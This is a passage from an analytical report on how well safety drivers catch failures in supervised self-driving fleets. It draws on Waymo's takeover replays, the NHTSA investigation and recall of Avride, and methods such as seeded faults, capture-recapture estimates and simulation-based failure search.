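A safety driver would probably have prevented Cruise from seeing this behaviour. The robotaxi moved off 4.7 seconds after the first car hit the pedestrian. Exponent cites research in which drivers took about two to three seconds to respond to unexpected hazards at night, so an attentive safety driver would have been braking by then. Koopman argues a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the robotaxi's first impact. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided that impact,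 but agrees that an alert one would not have driven on without checking what had happened. In both accounts, the pullover would not have happened, and the log would have ended with a person braking.

Supervised miles also contain few collisions of any kind. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues reported in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that Waymo's cars struck no pedestrians or cyclists in more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained operator. Those miles therefore gave Waymo no chance to see what its car would do after hitting someone.

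Much less is known about Cruise's earlier testing. California had allowed the company to operate without safety drivers and to charge for rides. Its engineers had clearly planned for collisions, since the software rated a collision's severity by what the car had hit and where, then chose how to stop. But Exponent did not review Cruise's overall safety systems, and neither did Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated the company's dealings with regulators. Parts of Exponent's report are also blacked out, so it is unclear whether Cruise ever tested the pullover with a dummy under the car.

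The crash therefore shows that a serious flaw in how a car behaves after a collision can reach a driverless fleet, but it doesn't show that takeovers had hidden this one. Perhaps no Cruise test car had been in a similar crash, in which case the flaw went unseen because such crashes are rare, and the driver's presence made no difference.

### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Developers can recover part of what a takeover cuts off by simulating the event as if the driver had done nothing. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo did this for its 2019 test drives:

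1. Waymo gave a simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. The driving software then carried on for a few seconds.
2. A check showed whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it did, Waymo replaced that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would try to avoid the collision, given realistic reaction times and limits on braking and swerving.
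4. If the two still touched, Waymo estimated the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car had hit.

The third step matters because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who turns out not to be crossing, and the operator takes over to keep up its speed. In the replay the car slows anyway, and the recorded car behind hits it because its driver had no reason to brake when the recording was made. If the test car had actually slowed, that driver would probably have slowed too.

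Waymo ran these replays on the software version that was in the car at the time. Engineers had used the takeovers to improve later versions, so testing these versions on the same events would have made the results look too good.

The cars had 20 real contacts, and the replays showed another 27 that would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. Waymo counted two of the real contacts as simulated because they were worse in the replay than in reality.

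| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |
| Serious enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 |

The replays added different kinds of contact to the record, as well as more of them. In all of the real rear-end collisions, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car, which an operator can do little to prevent. Almost half of the simulated contacts involved crossing or turning vehicles, often because another driver failed to give way, and the operator prevented these by taking over. An engineer who saw only the real contacts would have badly underestimated the danger at junctions.

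One of the 47 contacts happened in a car without an operator. Of the other 46, operators prevented 27, or about 59%. That figure differs from coverage because other people's mistakes caused most of the contacts, and because it leaves out hazardous behaviour that would have ended harmlessly.

### How far to trust a replay

The result of a replay depends on how the simulated people are assumed to behave. The one head-on collision in the table involved a driver going the wrong way late at night. In the simulation, Waymo's car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. That is plausible, but if the simulated driver had been alert, there might have been no collision to include in the table.

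Replays can also miss collisions. Waymo used its model of human behaviour only when the simulated car overlapped with somebody's recorded path, so the model could remove a collision but never add one. For example, a pedestrian might be about to step into the road when the safety driver brakes hard, then step back at the noise. In the replay the car doesn't brake, but the recorded pedestrian still steps back, and the car passes safely.

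Even a small rate of such errors could matter. Waymo found no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. The other 29 led to a simulated contact, so there were more than 29,000 disengagements in total. If Waymo had wrongly cleared just one in a thousand in its replays, it would have missed about as many contacts as it found. The true number of missed contacts is probably lower because most disengagements had nothing to do with safety, but nobody can check what would really have happened.

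Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that other collisions might have happened if, for example, another driver had been distracted. Their results use a single response for each road user, although Waymo wrote in 2020 that it also used models with a range of responses. Waymo also checked the simulated car's braking on a closed course, which is much easier than checking the behaviour of simulated pedestrians.

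Replays of this kind would not have revealed the flaw in Cruise's car. Waymo rated each simulated collision by its first impact and did not model later ones, because it is hard to predict how vehicles move after they collide. In 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles in similar driving conditions, there was no second impact or it was no worse than the first. Ignoring later impacts is reasonable for those crashes, but a pedestrian trapped under a car can suffer severe further injuries if the car moves again. Simulating that would require reproducing the blocked lidars, the map error and a body resisting the wheels, so testing it with a dummy on a closed course is probably easier.

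A replay also needs a takeover to start from, so it can't reveal failures that drivers missed or situations they kept the car out of. Waymo's other method in 2020 was to run its software through old driving logs, including stretches where nobody had intervened. That could show how the software would handle the school at closing time, if a car had recorded the scene while a person drove. But the children in that recording would be reacting to a careful human driver, so it wouldn't show how they would react to the software's driving.

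Better simulation does not solve this problem. As *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* points out, even a perfect simulator leaves engineers to decide which events to simulate. Engineers can search for new failures without waiting for a takeover, but they have to invent the situations that their drivers avoided.

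## What crash and disengagement records from supervised fleets show

Public records do not show whether the failures of real test fleets have become harder for safety drivers to catch. Developers must report crashes, and in California they have also reported disengagements, but no fleet publishes enough about both for outsiders to calculate coverage. The best-documented recent case is Avride, a robotaxi company whose cars crashed at least 16 times in about four months with safety drivers behind the wheel.

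### The Avride investigation

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required developers to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Reports from one developer, Avride, led NHTSA to open an investigation on 6 May 2026. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the investigation covers 16 crashes, all of which happened in Dallas or Austin, Texas, while the automation was driving and an operator was supervising from the driver's seat. Avride had been offering rides to the public in Dallas through Uber since December 2025.

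NHTSA's investigators watched video of every crash. They saw Avride's cars change lanes into vehicles beside them, fail to slow for stopped or slow traffic, fail to avoid vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA wrote that this "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

Avride's fullest reply appears in The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes With Safety Drivers*. The company said that its cars were moving slowly in most cases, that other road users had triggered many of the crashes, and that incidents per mile had steadily fallen.

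Avride's crash reports largely support what it said about speed and other road users. In 13 of the 16 crashes, its car was traveling at 2 to 30 mph, with a median of 17 mph. Avride's car ran into something in seven of those 13 crashes, and another driver cut across its path in the other six. In Avride's *Report 31101-14509* (2026), for example, an SUV driver ignored a stop sign.

The one alleged injury is also no longer in the record. Avride's *Report 31101-13612* (2026) describes the crash, in which the car clipped the open door of a parked pickup. The other party's insurer told Avride of an injury in January but never documented it, and Avride removed it from the report in May.

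Outsiders can't check whether the incident rate fell, because Avride gave no mileage. NHTSA does not ask for mileage, as two US senators complained in a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Even if the rate did fall, coverage may have fallen too, as it does in the model of the repair loop.

### The recall

In August 2026 Avride recalled the driving software on all 223 of its systems. The filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (NHTSA, 2026), describes cars that could veer, merge or change lanes without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane. Avride had already made the main repair in three updates released between 5 January and 26 March, and the last had reached every car by 27 April, before NHTSA opened its investigation. NHTSA asked for more information in June, Avride answered on 7 August, and its safety board decided on 13 August that the old problem warranted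 a recall.

Avride wrote that NHTSA had cited 21 incidents when it opened the investigation. In its opening document, NHTSA counts 16 crashes and lists 18 reports, three of which are versions of the same report. Neither Avride nor NHTSA explains why the figures differ. In an older summary, NHTSA warns that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric", since one crash can produce several.

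The stated cause is "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the software may make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". This describes the hazardous behaviour but doesn't identify the fault clearly enough for an engineer at another company to tell whether Avride's software failed to detect the other vehicle, mispredicted its path or planned badly around it.

Avride also wrote that these manoeuvres could come with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. If so, they belong with the sudden swerves that even an attentive person struggles to correct. This explanation is plausible for some of the crashes, but it is also the one most favourable to the operators. It is hard to accept for Avride's *Report 31101-14150* (2026), in which the car changed lanes into a pickup in slow traffic at 2 mph. At that speed a car moves less than a metre in the second that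 a driver needs to react. The operator may have expected the car to stop, or may not have been watching. The videos might show what happened, but NHTSA had not released them when The Autopian wrote about the case.

The updates limited the car's sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software detected a possible conflict. A further update in July added a collision warning for the operator, which makes the failure easier to catch rather than less frequent.

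Avride wrote that the updates up to March had "resolved" the problem, but a crash in April casts doubt on that. Avride's *Report 31101-13616* (2026) describes a crash in December, in which a car moved left around a parked pickup and hit a van in the next lane. In April, another car moved left around a stationary work truck and hit a pickup in the next lane. Avride's *Report 31101-14818* (2026) lists that car's software as RC-03-27, which, judging by its number, is one day newer than the last of the three updates. Either the repair missed some cases or a different fault produced the same behaviour. The operator failed to prevent the crash both times, but two crashes are far too few to show that the remaining lane-change failures had become harder to catch.

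### Did the operators try to intervene?

News coverage has probably left many readers thinking that Avride's safety monitors hardly ever reacted. The claim seems to start with *Avride autonomous vehicle* (2026), an 8 May news story that said only one of the reported crashes "describes" the monitor attempting to intervene. KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026) was similarly careful. The Next Web's *Uber's robotaxi partner crashed 16 times in four months* dropped the distinction between what was described and what happened, stating that the monitor had tried to intervene in only one of the 16 crashes. The website Live in the Future went further and calculated a "93.75% failure-to-act rate".

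NHTSA's opening document contains no such count, so the claim rests on the short accounts that Avride wrote for its crash reports. In 13 of the 16 accounts, Avride mentions no action by the operator before impact. That fits the careful version of the claim, but it does not show that the operators did nothing, because someone filling in the form might easily leave out an operator who braked half a second too late.

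The way NHTSA chose the crashes matters more. It selected crashes in which the automation was still driving on impact. An operator who takes over normally switches the automation off, so a crash that followed a takeover would usually not qualify. Avride did report such crashes. In Avride's *Report 31101-14652* (2026) the safety driver took over at a junction and turned left where the car had planned to go straight on. In Avride's *Report 31101-14142* (2026) the operator had taken over to reverse away from a crosswalk. Neither is among the 16. (Neither takeover looks like an attempt to prevent a crash, either.)

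Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, presented NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes reported between July 2021 and June 2025, nearly all involving cars and other light vehicles. In roughly a quarter of the crashes with a safety driver and automation that was on shortly before impact, the driver had deliberately switched it off. A list restricted to crashes with the automation still on would leave these out, including any in which the driver took over to avoid the crash and failed.

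### Why a list of crashes cannot show coverage

Even a complete list of crashes would leave out the ones that safety drivers prevented. Suppose two fleets each have 16 crashes, but drivers prevented another 1,584 in the first fleet and only 16 in the second. Their crash lists could be identical, even though drivers prevented 99% of potential crashes in the first fleet and 50% in the second. Live in the Future's 93.75% has this problem in addition to the others, because it leaves out every time an Avride operator took over and no crash followed.

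Comparing crashes over time doesn't solve the problem. Avride's 13 crashes seem to show a striking change:

| Month | Avride's car ran into something | Another driver cut across its path |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 2 | 0 |
| February 2026 | 1 | 3 |
| March 2026 | 0 | 3 |

This does not seem to be the predicted shift towards failures that are harder to catch. In December, a car scraped a stationary dumpster in daylight at 17 mph, according to Avride's *Report 31101-13621* (2026). The operator presumably had several seconds to see the dumpster, much more notice than an SUV gives when it runs a stop sign.

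But the same table could result from repairs alone, with no change in what operators catch. Avride's updates made its cars change lanes more cautiously, but no update can stop other people from running stop signs. Some of the later crashes may not involve an automation failure. The fleet was also growing, so there were more cars for other drivers to hit. The dumpster may also have been harder to avoid than it sounds, because the contact was on the car's right side and the gap there is difficult to judge from the operator's seat on the left.

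Measuring a change in coverage requires knowing how often operators successfully intervened, by type of failure and software version. If operators stopped 200 bad lane changes and missed 3 before an update, then stopped 10 and missed 3 after it, coverage of bad lane changes fell from 98.5% to 77%. If they instead stopped 10 and missed none after the update, coverage probably didn't fall. Avride has at least some of this information, since its recall filing says that its staff reassessed the incidents alongside disengagement data and near-miss records. The filing gives no numbers from either.

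The public reports also don't help much in sorting crashes by software version. All 13 list the version as "v1.0", although Avride released updates during those months. The recall documents also differ on which versions are covered. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), names only versions before the first of these updates, whereas Avride's filing covers all versions before July.

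### Comparing crashes with and without a safety driver

Comparing supervised cars with driverless ones is another way to look for failures that safety drivers miss. If safety drivers caught most failures but often missed those involving debris and other low objects, these objects should account for a larger share of crashes in supervised cars than in driverless ones.

In Espeland's figures, stationary or miscellaneous objects other than parked vehicles accounted for 14 of 21 frontal crashes (67%) with a safety driver and the automation on, and 88 of 106 (83%) without a safety driver. Drivers may therefore be better at spotting such objects than the laboratory results suggest. But 21 crashes is a small sample, and the two groups probably came from different companies, cities and years. Only 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in 2021 involved a car without a safety driver, compared with 89% in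 the first half of 2025.

The sideswipe figures are more informative about Avride. Over four years, NHTSA counted 30 same-direction sideswipes involving test cars with the automation on and a safety driver on board. The test car struck the other vehicle in only one of them. Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles at least three times between December and February, and again in April. Either Avride's software was unusually bad at changing lanes, its operators were unusually bad at intervening, or both.

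When the safety driver had deliberately switched the automation off, the test car was the striking vehicle in 8 of 24 sideswipes. Some of these drivers may have taken over too late to stop a dangerous lane change. Others may have steered into a vehicle that the automation would have avoided. A developer could tell these two cases apart by replaying the takeovers in simulation, as Waymo did, but NHTSA's data aren't enough to do so. Espeland stresses that the analysis is descriptive and makes no claims about safety.

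### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin had 14 crashes between its 2025 launch and the spring of 2026, according to The Next Web. The article also cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that this was about four times the human rate. At launch, the service had a monitor in the front passenger seat, who cannot steer or brake as readily as someone behind the wheel. A monitor could notice every mistake and still be unable to correct many of them, so the crashes are even weaker evidence about what people fail to notice.

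Comparing Tesla's 14 crashes with Avride's 16 makes little sense. The two services ran for different lengths of time, NHTSA does not require either company to disclose its mileage, and the 16 are a selection of Avride's crashes. The Next Web's total also does not show how many of Tesla's crashes happened with a monitor on board.

Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of crashes involving its Full Self-Driving software, according to the letter from Senator Markey's office. When those details are missing, nobody outside Tesla can sort the crashes even in simple ways that are possible for Avride's, such as separating lane-change crashes from those other drivers caused.

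The senators also objected to how Tesla counts crashes in its published safety statistics for customers' cars. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the software was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses a 30-second window. If a driver takes over as the car drifts towards a barrier, and the car spins and hits something eight seconds later, NHTSA would count the crash but Tesla would not. The shorter window therefore tends to exclude crashes in which the driver noticed the danger but couldn't fully recover from it.

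### California's disengagement reports

California's disengagement reports give the miles driven and include many of the successful catches that crash reports leave out, but they don't include any failures that the driver missed.

Journalists and companies have often treated fewer disengagements per mile as a sign of better driving. It may be, but the number of interventions depends on both the car and the driver:

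interventions = hazardous behaviours × coverage

Suppose a car produces 100 hazardous behaviours over some distance, and its drivers stop 90 and miss 10. The following year they stop only 45 over the same distance. If drivers still stop 90% of hazardous behaviours, the car now produces 50 and they miss 5. But if the car has not improved, it still produces 100 and they miss 55. The disengagement report would look the same in both cases. It would also look the same if the company had moved to easier roads or had told its drivers to wait longer before taking over, as at least one Chinese company did.

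Crash and intervention counts are more informative together than separately. In the worked example of the repair loop, there was one crash for every 95 interventions before the repairs, and one for every 25 after engineers had fixed most of the easy faults and none of the hard ones. If a fleet's interventions fall much faster than its crashes, its operator therefore has some reason to suspect that safety drivers are catching a smaller share of failures.

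This comparison works only if drivers keep the same threshold for taking over, the failures they miss stay as likely to cause a crash as before, and the crash count excludes collisions unrelated to the automation's mistakes. If a fleet is rear-ended at the same rate every year, its crashes per intervention will rise as its software improves, because drivers intervene less often. Small fleets also have too few crashes for the ratio to mean much.

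The rules California adopted in April 2026 move away from the yearly disengagement report. Companies instead report failures that affect the system's ability to drive, as well as events such as hard braking and stuck cars. This removes a statistic that was easy to misread and gave companies a reason to discourage takeovers. Reports of hard braking may also reveal near misses in which the safety driver did nothing. But the change could make coverage harder to study. If a driver takes over from a car that is working as designed but driving badly, the company may not consider that a system failure, and one of the few public records of what drivers catch would disappear.

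### Templeton's defence of supervised testing

The lack of evidence about coverage does not make supervised testing reckless. Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's self-driving car project in its early years, defended supervised testing soon after the death in Tempe. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018), he concedes that testing puts the public at risk and asks how that risk compares with other risks people accept.

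Templeton argues that developers should treat a test car and its safety driver as a single system, and that if this system crashes no more often than an ordinary motorist, testing it is no worse than sending someone out in an ordinary car. Society already lets learner drivers practise on public roads with an instructor, who may have a second brake pedal. Their practice benefits only themselves, while what developers learn from one test car improves the whole fleet. Society also accepts the risk from pizza delivery, which has a much smaller benefit than testing. Simulation and test tracks can reduce the need for road testing but not replace it, because nobody would trust a driverless car without a good record on real roads.

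This is a sensible standard, and a fall in coverage doesn't by itself violate it. But Templeton predicts the combined risk from separate measurements of the car and the driver, which works only if their errors are "reasonably independent", as he assumes. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one failure in 1,000. If those errors are independent, there will be one uncaught failure per million miles. If repairs then make the car ten times better, the same method predicts one per 10 million miles. But if the repairs removed only failures that the driver always caught, the driver now misses one in 100 of those that remain, and there is still one uncaught failure per million miles.

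Templeton allows for some dependence between the car's errors and the driver's. Drivers may pay more attention in complicated traffic, where the car is more likely to go wrong, which would make the combined system safer than if the two were independent. He also acknowledges that complacency has the opposite effect, and suggests a "valley of danger" similar to the one Koopman and Osyk describe.

A developer can avoid the assumption by measuring how often the supervised car crashes, but this takes a lot of driving. Templeton estimates that an ordinary motorist has an accident reported to the police about once every 500,000 miles. To show with 95% confidence that a supervised car does better, a developer would need about 1.5 million miles without such an accident, and the software and drivers would have to perform about equally well throughout.

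Without Avride's mileage, there is no way to tell whether its supervised cars were nearly as safe as ordinary traffic or several times more dangerous. Templeton puts the ordinary rate of small dings at one per 100,000 miles, so 16 would be normal for 1.6 million miles. To cover that distance between early December and the end of March, 200 cars would have had to average about 67 miles a day each. Robotaxis can easily drive that far, but Shepardson reported for Reuters that Avride reached 200 cars only in April and was adding dozens a month, so the earlier fleet was smaller and each car would have needed to drive farther. Avride also had crashes that are not among the 16.

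## Ways to find and count the failures safety drivers miss

A developer can learn far more than outsiders about how well its safety drivers catch failures, because it controls the cars and keeps the recordings. It can stage failures and count how many the drivers catch, or look for failures in ways that don't depend on the drivers. There is little published evidence from real test fleets for any of these methods, so much of the case for them comes from other fields, simulation or arithmetic.

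### Seeded faults

A *seeded fault* is an error that testers introduce on purpose to measure how often a supervisor catches such errors. Airports have used seeded faults since around 2000, through a system called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener, who doesn't know the threat is fake, should press a button to report it, and a message then reveals the test. Because the airport knows how many fake threats it inserted, it can calculate the share that each screener caught. It can't do this for real bombs because nobody knows how many got through.

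Missing a fake bomb harms nobody because it exists only on the screen, but a seeded driving error moves a real car. A developer would therefore normally use a simulator or a closed track. On public roads, a developer could, without causing harm, leave a lorry off the driver's display while the software still detects it and brakes for it. This would test whether the driver notices the omission, but not whether the driver would have braked in time. The BMW researchers in Arizona seeded real errors on public highways, but only with a trained safety driver in the passenger seat and no other vehicle nearby.

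A useful test needs a fair number of seeds. If drivers catch 71 out of 100, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. A test of that size can detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 71%, but not a fall of two or three points after a single update.

A driver who meets a seeded fault every ten minutes expects the next one, so frequent seeds measure what an alert driver can catch. Seeds must be rare to include the effect of lost attention, and at one per four-hour session, 100 seeds take 400 hours in the simulator. A developer that only wants to know whether its remaining failures have become harder to catch can use frequent seeds and save most of that time.

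The hardest part is choosing the seeds. A developer's list of past takeovers is the obvious source, but it contains only failures that drivers caught. In the worked example of the repair loop, drivers caught 85.5 easy behaviours and 5 hard ones before the repairs. If the developer drew its seeds from these catches, 94% of them would be easy, and drivers would catch about 93% of the seeds but only 71% of the failures that remained after engineers had fixed most of the easy ones. The test would make coverage appear to have improved since before the repairs, when it had become much worse.

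Popov and Strigini raised the same objection to seeding bugs in software. Better seeds come from failures that someone other than the driver found, for example in the logs, in simulation or through a complaint. The developer can keep the old software versions that contain these faults and have drivers supervise them in a simulator, to measure how often drivers catch each type of failure. The developer should then weight these catch rates by how often the current version produces each type.

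Seeding can't represent faults that nobody has found. Those are probably harder to catch than the known ones, so seeding likely overestimates the share of faults that safety drivers catch.

### Two reviewers and the failures that both missed

If two people separately watch the same week of recordings and list every hazardous behaviour they see, the overlap between their lists gives some idea of how many behaviours both missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many animals live in the wild. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many bugs remain after an inspection.

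If the first reviewer finds *n₁* events, the second finds *n₂*, and *m* events are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In a made-up example, one reviewer finds 60 events, a second finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found two-thirds of the first reviewer's events. If the second reviewer's 50 events are also two-thirds of all the events, the total is 75. Together the reviewers found 70 different events, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

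This reasoning fails when some events are harder than others for both reviewers to spot. Suppose there are 100 events, 50 easy to spot and 50 hard. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting each easy event and a 20% chance of spotting each hard one.

| | Easy events | Hard events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Expected finds, each reviewer | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Expected finds on both lists | 40.5 | 2 | 42.5 |
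| Found by at least one reviewer | 49.5 | 18 | 67.5 |

The formula gives 55 × 55 / 42.5, or about 71. The developer would conclude that its reviewers had missed three or four events, when they had missed 32 or 33, nearly all of them hard. The estimate is too low because both people found the same easy events, and the more their lists overlap, the fewer missed events the formula gives.

If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two reviewers' chances of spotting a given event, and *N* is now the true number of events, then the estimate comes out at roughly

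N × mean(p₁) × mean(p₂) / [mean(p₁) × mean(p₂) + Cov(p₁, p₂)]

A positive covariance makes the estimate too low. The covariance is nearly always positive for two safety drivers, or for two people watching video, because low objects and dim light are difficult for both. Adding more observers of the same kind doesn't solve this.

The estimate is more accurate when the second reviewer is of a different kind from the first. If a computer check replaces the second person and finds half of the easy events and half of the hard ones, it finds 50 events, of which the first reviewer also found 27.5. The formula then gives exactly 100, the true total. The check is worse than the person at finding easy events and no better overall, but the estimate is right because the check's misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If the check were better at finding hard events than easy ones, the estimate would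 be too high, which is a safer error than one that is too low.

Estimating easy and hard events separately also works in principle. The formula gives 50 for each group in the table. But the estimate for hard events depends on an overlap of just two events. One more would change it to 33, and one fewer would change it to 100.

The same arithmetic can estimate coverage, with the safety driver as one of the reviewers. If a review of the recordings finds 50 hazardous behaviours and the driver had stopped 40 of them, coverage is about 80%. The reviewer mustn't see the takeovers, though. A reviewer who sees the car suddenly brake under manual control will know that something was wrong and find nearly everything that the driver caught, so coverage will look too high. Cutting each clip just before the takeover helps, and adding similar clips without a takeover would stop the cut from being a clue.

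### Checking every log automatically

A person can review a week of recordings from a few cars, but not everything a large fleet records. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Software can search all of the recordings for near misses, such as a pass within half a metre of a cyclist, and for broken rules, such as entering a junction on a red light.

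These checks work whether or not the driver noticed anything, so they can find the harmless misses that never reach engineers in the model of the repair loop. But they have a serious weakness if they rely on the objects that the car detected while it was driving. If the car drives over a plank it never detected, the record looks the same as one of an empty road. A developer can reduce the problem by analysing the raw sensor data again with slower, more powerful software, which can also use recordings made later, when the car was closer and the plank filled more of the picture. A jolt at the wheels would be another clue.

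False alarms limit how sensitive the checks can be. At two million miles a week, one false alarm every 100 miles produces 20,000 clips. If each takes a minute to review, that is full-time work for about eight people. One false alarm every 1,000 miles would keep one person busy, but a check that raises fewer alarms will usually miss more failures. A check for broken rules also finds only violations of rules that somebody has programmed into it.

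Engineers can also use the logs to compare the software's choices with a person's. While someone drives by hand, the software runs in the background and records what it would have done, which is often called "shadow mode". If the person brakes for a lorry and the software would have carried on, engineers have a possible failure to examine. The person only has to respond to the lorry, whereas a safety driver must first work out whether the software has detected it, which leaves little time to act.

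Most differences will be harmless, because people and software often choose different speeds and gaps. As with replays of takeovers, the recording also stops being a reliable guide once the software would have acted differently.

The comparison with human drivers misses mistakes that people also make. Education Week (2026) reported that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, citing survey-based figures from an association of state school-transport directors. If a car's software learned to do the same, its driving might look normal compared with that of ordinary motorists, but a simple rule check would flag it.

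### Searching for failures in simulation

Logs contain only situations the fleet has encountered. To find failures in other situations, developers can generate thousands of variations in simulation and look for ones in which the car crashes.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In its "Driving Intelligence Test", the car drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Other vehicles behave dangerously much more often than in real traffic, so that failures show up sooner.

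A statistical correction called *importance sampling* then adjusts for the extra danger. If the test makes drivers run red lights 1,000 times as often as they really do, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The test therefore gives both examples of failures and an estimate of how often crashes would happen in normal traffic. Before adding the extra danger, Liu and colleagues checked that their simulated human drivers crashed about as often as real ones in Michigan (2.93 and 3.00 crashes per million miles, respectively).

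In about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated rate was one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers describe three problems that they found without knowing how the software worked:

- When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, the car sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. Autoware's developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.
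- When the car had right of way, it did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path, which caused several crashes.
- When turning left on a green light, the car stopped for a vehicle that was facing a red one, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

The roundabout fault is the best evidence for the method, because a fixed list of test scenarios could easily have missed it. But Autoware crashes so often that almost any thorough test would find something, and a search of a much better system would take more work and might find less.

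Liu and colleagues also did not test perception. They gave the software the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, both in simulation and in a test on the real track, where a physical car drove among virtual vehicles. The search therefore could not find failures such as the radar missing a low object or the cameras losing a pedestrian in the dark, which may be among the hardest for a safety driver to catch. The researchers suggest adding simulated sensor data, which other companies have begun to provide.

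Testers can also start from near misses. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents a program called Foresee, which searches simulated drives that ended safely for moments when another road user nearly crossed the car's path. It then reruns a short clip around each moment with a small change. In one case, a slow vehicle had narrowly missed the test car. When Foresee replaced the slow vehicle with a faster model, the two collided.

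In 34,416 simulations, Foresee found 129% more failures than a version that picked moments at random, and 38% more than SelfOracle, an existing program that predicts when a driving system will go wrong. It was also 2.5 times as fast as the random version. These results support checking logs for near misses, since they suggest that actual failures tend to occur in similar situations. But in a simulator Foresee has access to the exact position of every vehicle, while a real car's log contains only what its sensors picked up. Foresee also counts only collisions, so it would not count a car illegally passing a stopped school bus as a failure if the car hit no one.

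An extreme enough search will produce crashes that nobody could have avoided, such as one where a vehicle swerves across the road a few metres ahead. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that most methods built around critical situations create such impossible tests and then wrongly fail the car. Engineers who treated these crashes as faults would waste time they could spend on real faults. Mcity's separate set of preset scenarios avoids the problem by leaving out cases that would require harder braking than human drivers have managed.

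Li and colleagues also tested eight open-source driving systems and found that, for most of them, passing a difficult test did not guarantee passing an easier one. Developers therefore need to test ordinary situations as well as the most dangerous ones, which makes a thorough search much longer.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Naziri and Stocco asked whether a safety driver would have caught the failures they found. A driver would notice a car stuck in a roundabout, but one that is a little slow to yield might look fine until it is too late to brake. A developer could test this by showing these failures to its drivers as seeded faults.

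### School buses and outside observers

Waymo's trouble with school buses is an example of what people outside a company can detect. The cars had no safety driver on board, so the case isn't evidence of what safety drivers miss.

Traffic in the United States generally has to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of its cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. The software had features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Those features had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The change exposed a fault in those features, and the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as if it were in the bus's way.

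Waymo reports that its own field monitoring, which it doesn't describe, identified the first known event, on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. That day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus and past children getting off. A media report about the Atlanta car led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo doesn't say whether this was the event it identified, and the descriptions differ. In Waymo's account the car slowed to 5 mph, while in NHTSA's it stopped before driving around the bus.

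News of the Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review recordings from cameras on its buses. It found 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The bus drivers, who were at the scene, had not reported any of them, an assistant chief of the district's police force said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

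In October, Waymo's engineers traced the fault while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses, so Waymo must already have been counting such events itself rather than relying on the district alone. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. The district's 19 citations cover a longer period, which began about a month before the faulty release was in wide use, so some may have had another cause.

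The public documents don't show how many of those 19 Waymo had found by itself. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The first answer would show how well Waymo's monitoring worked, with the district's list serving as the second reviewer. The list suits that role well because bus cameras record violations regardless of how easily Waymo's software finds them. The second answer would give the number of encounters needed to turn the count of incidents into a violation rate.

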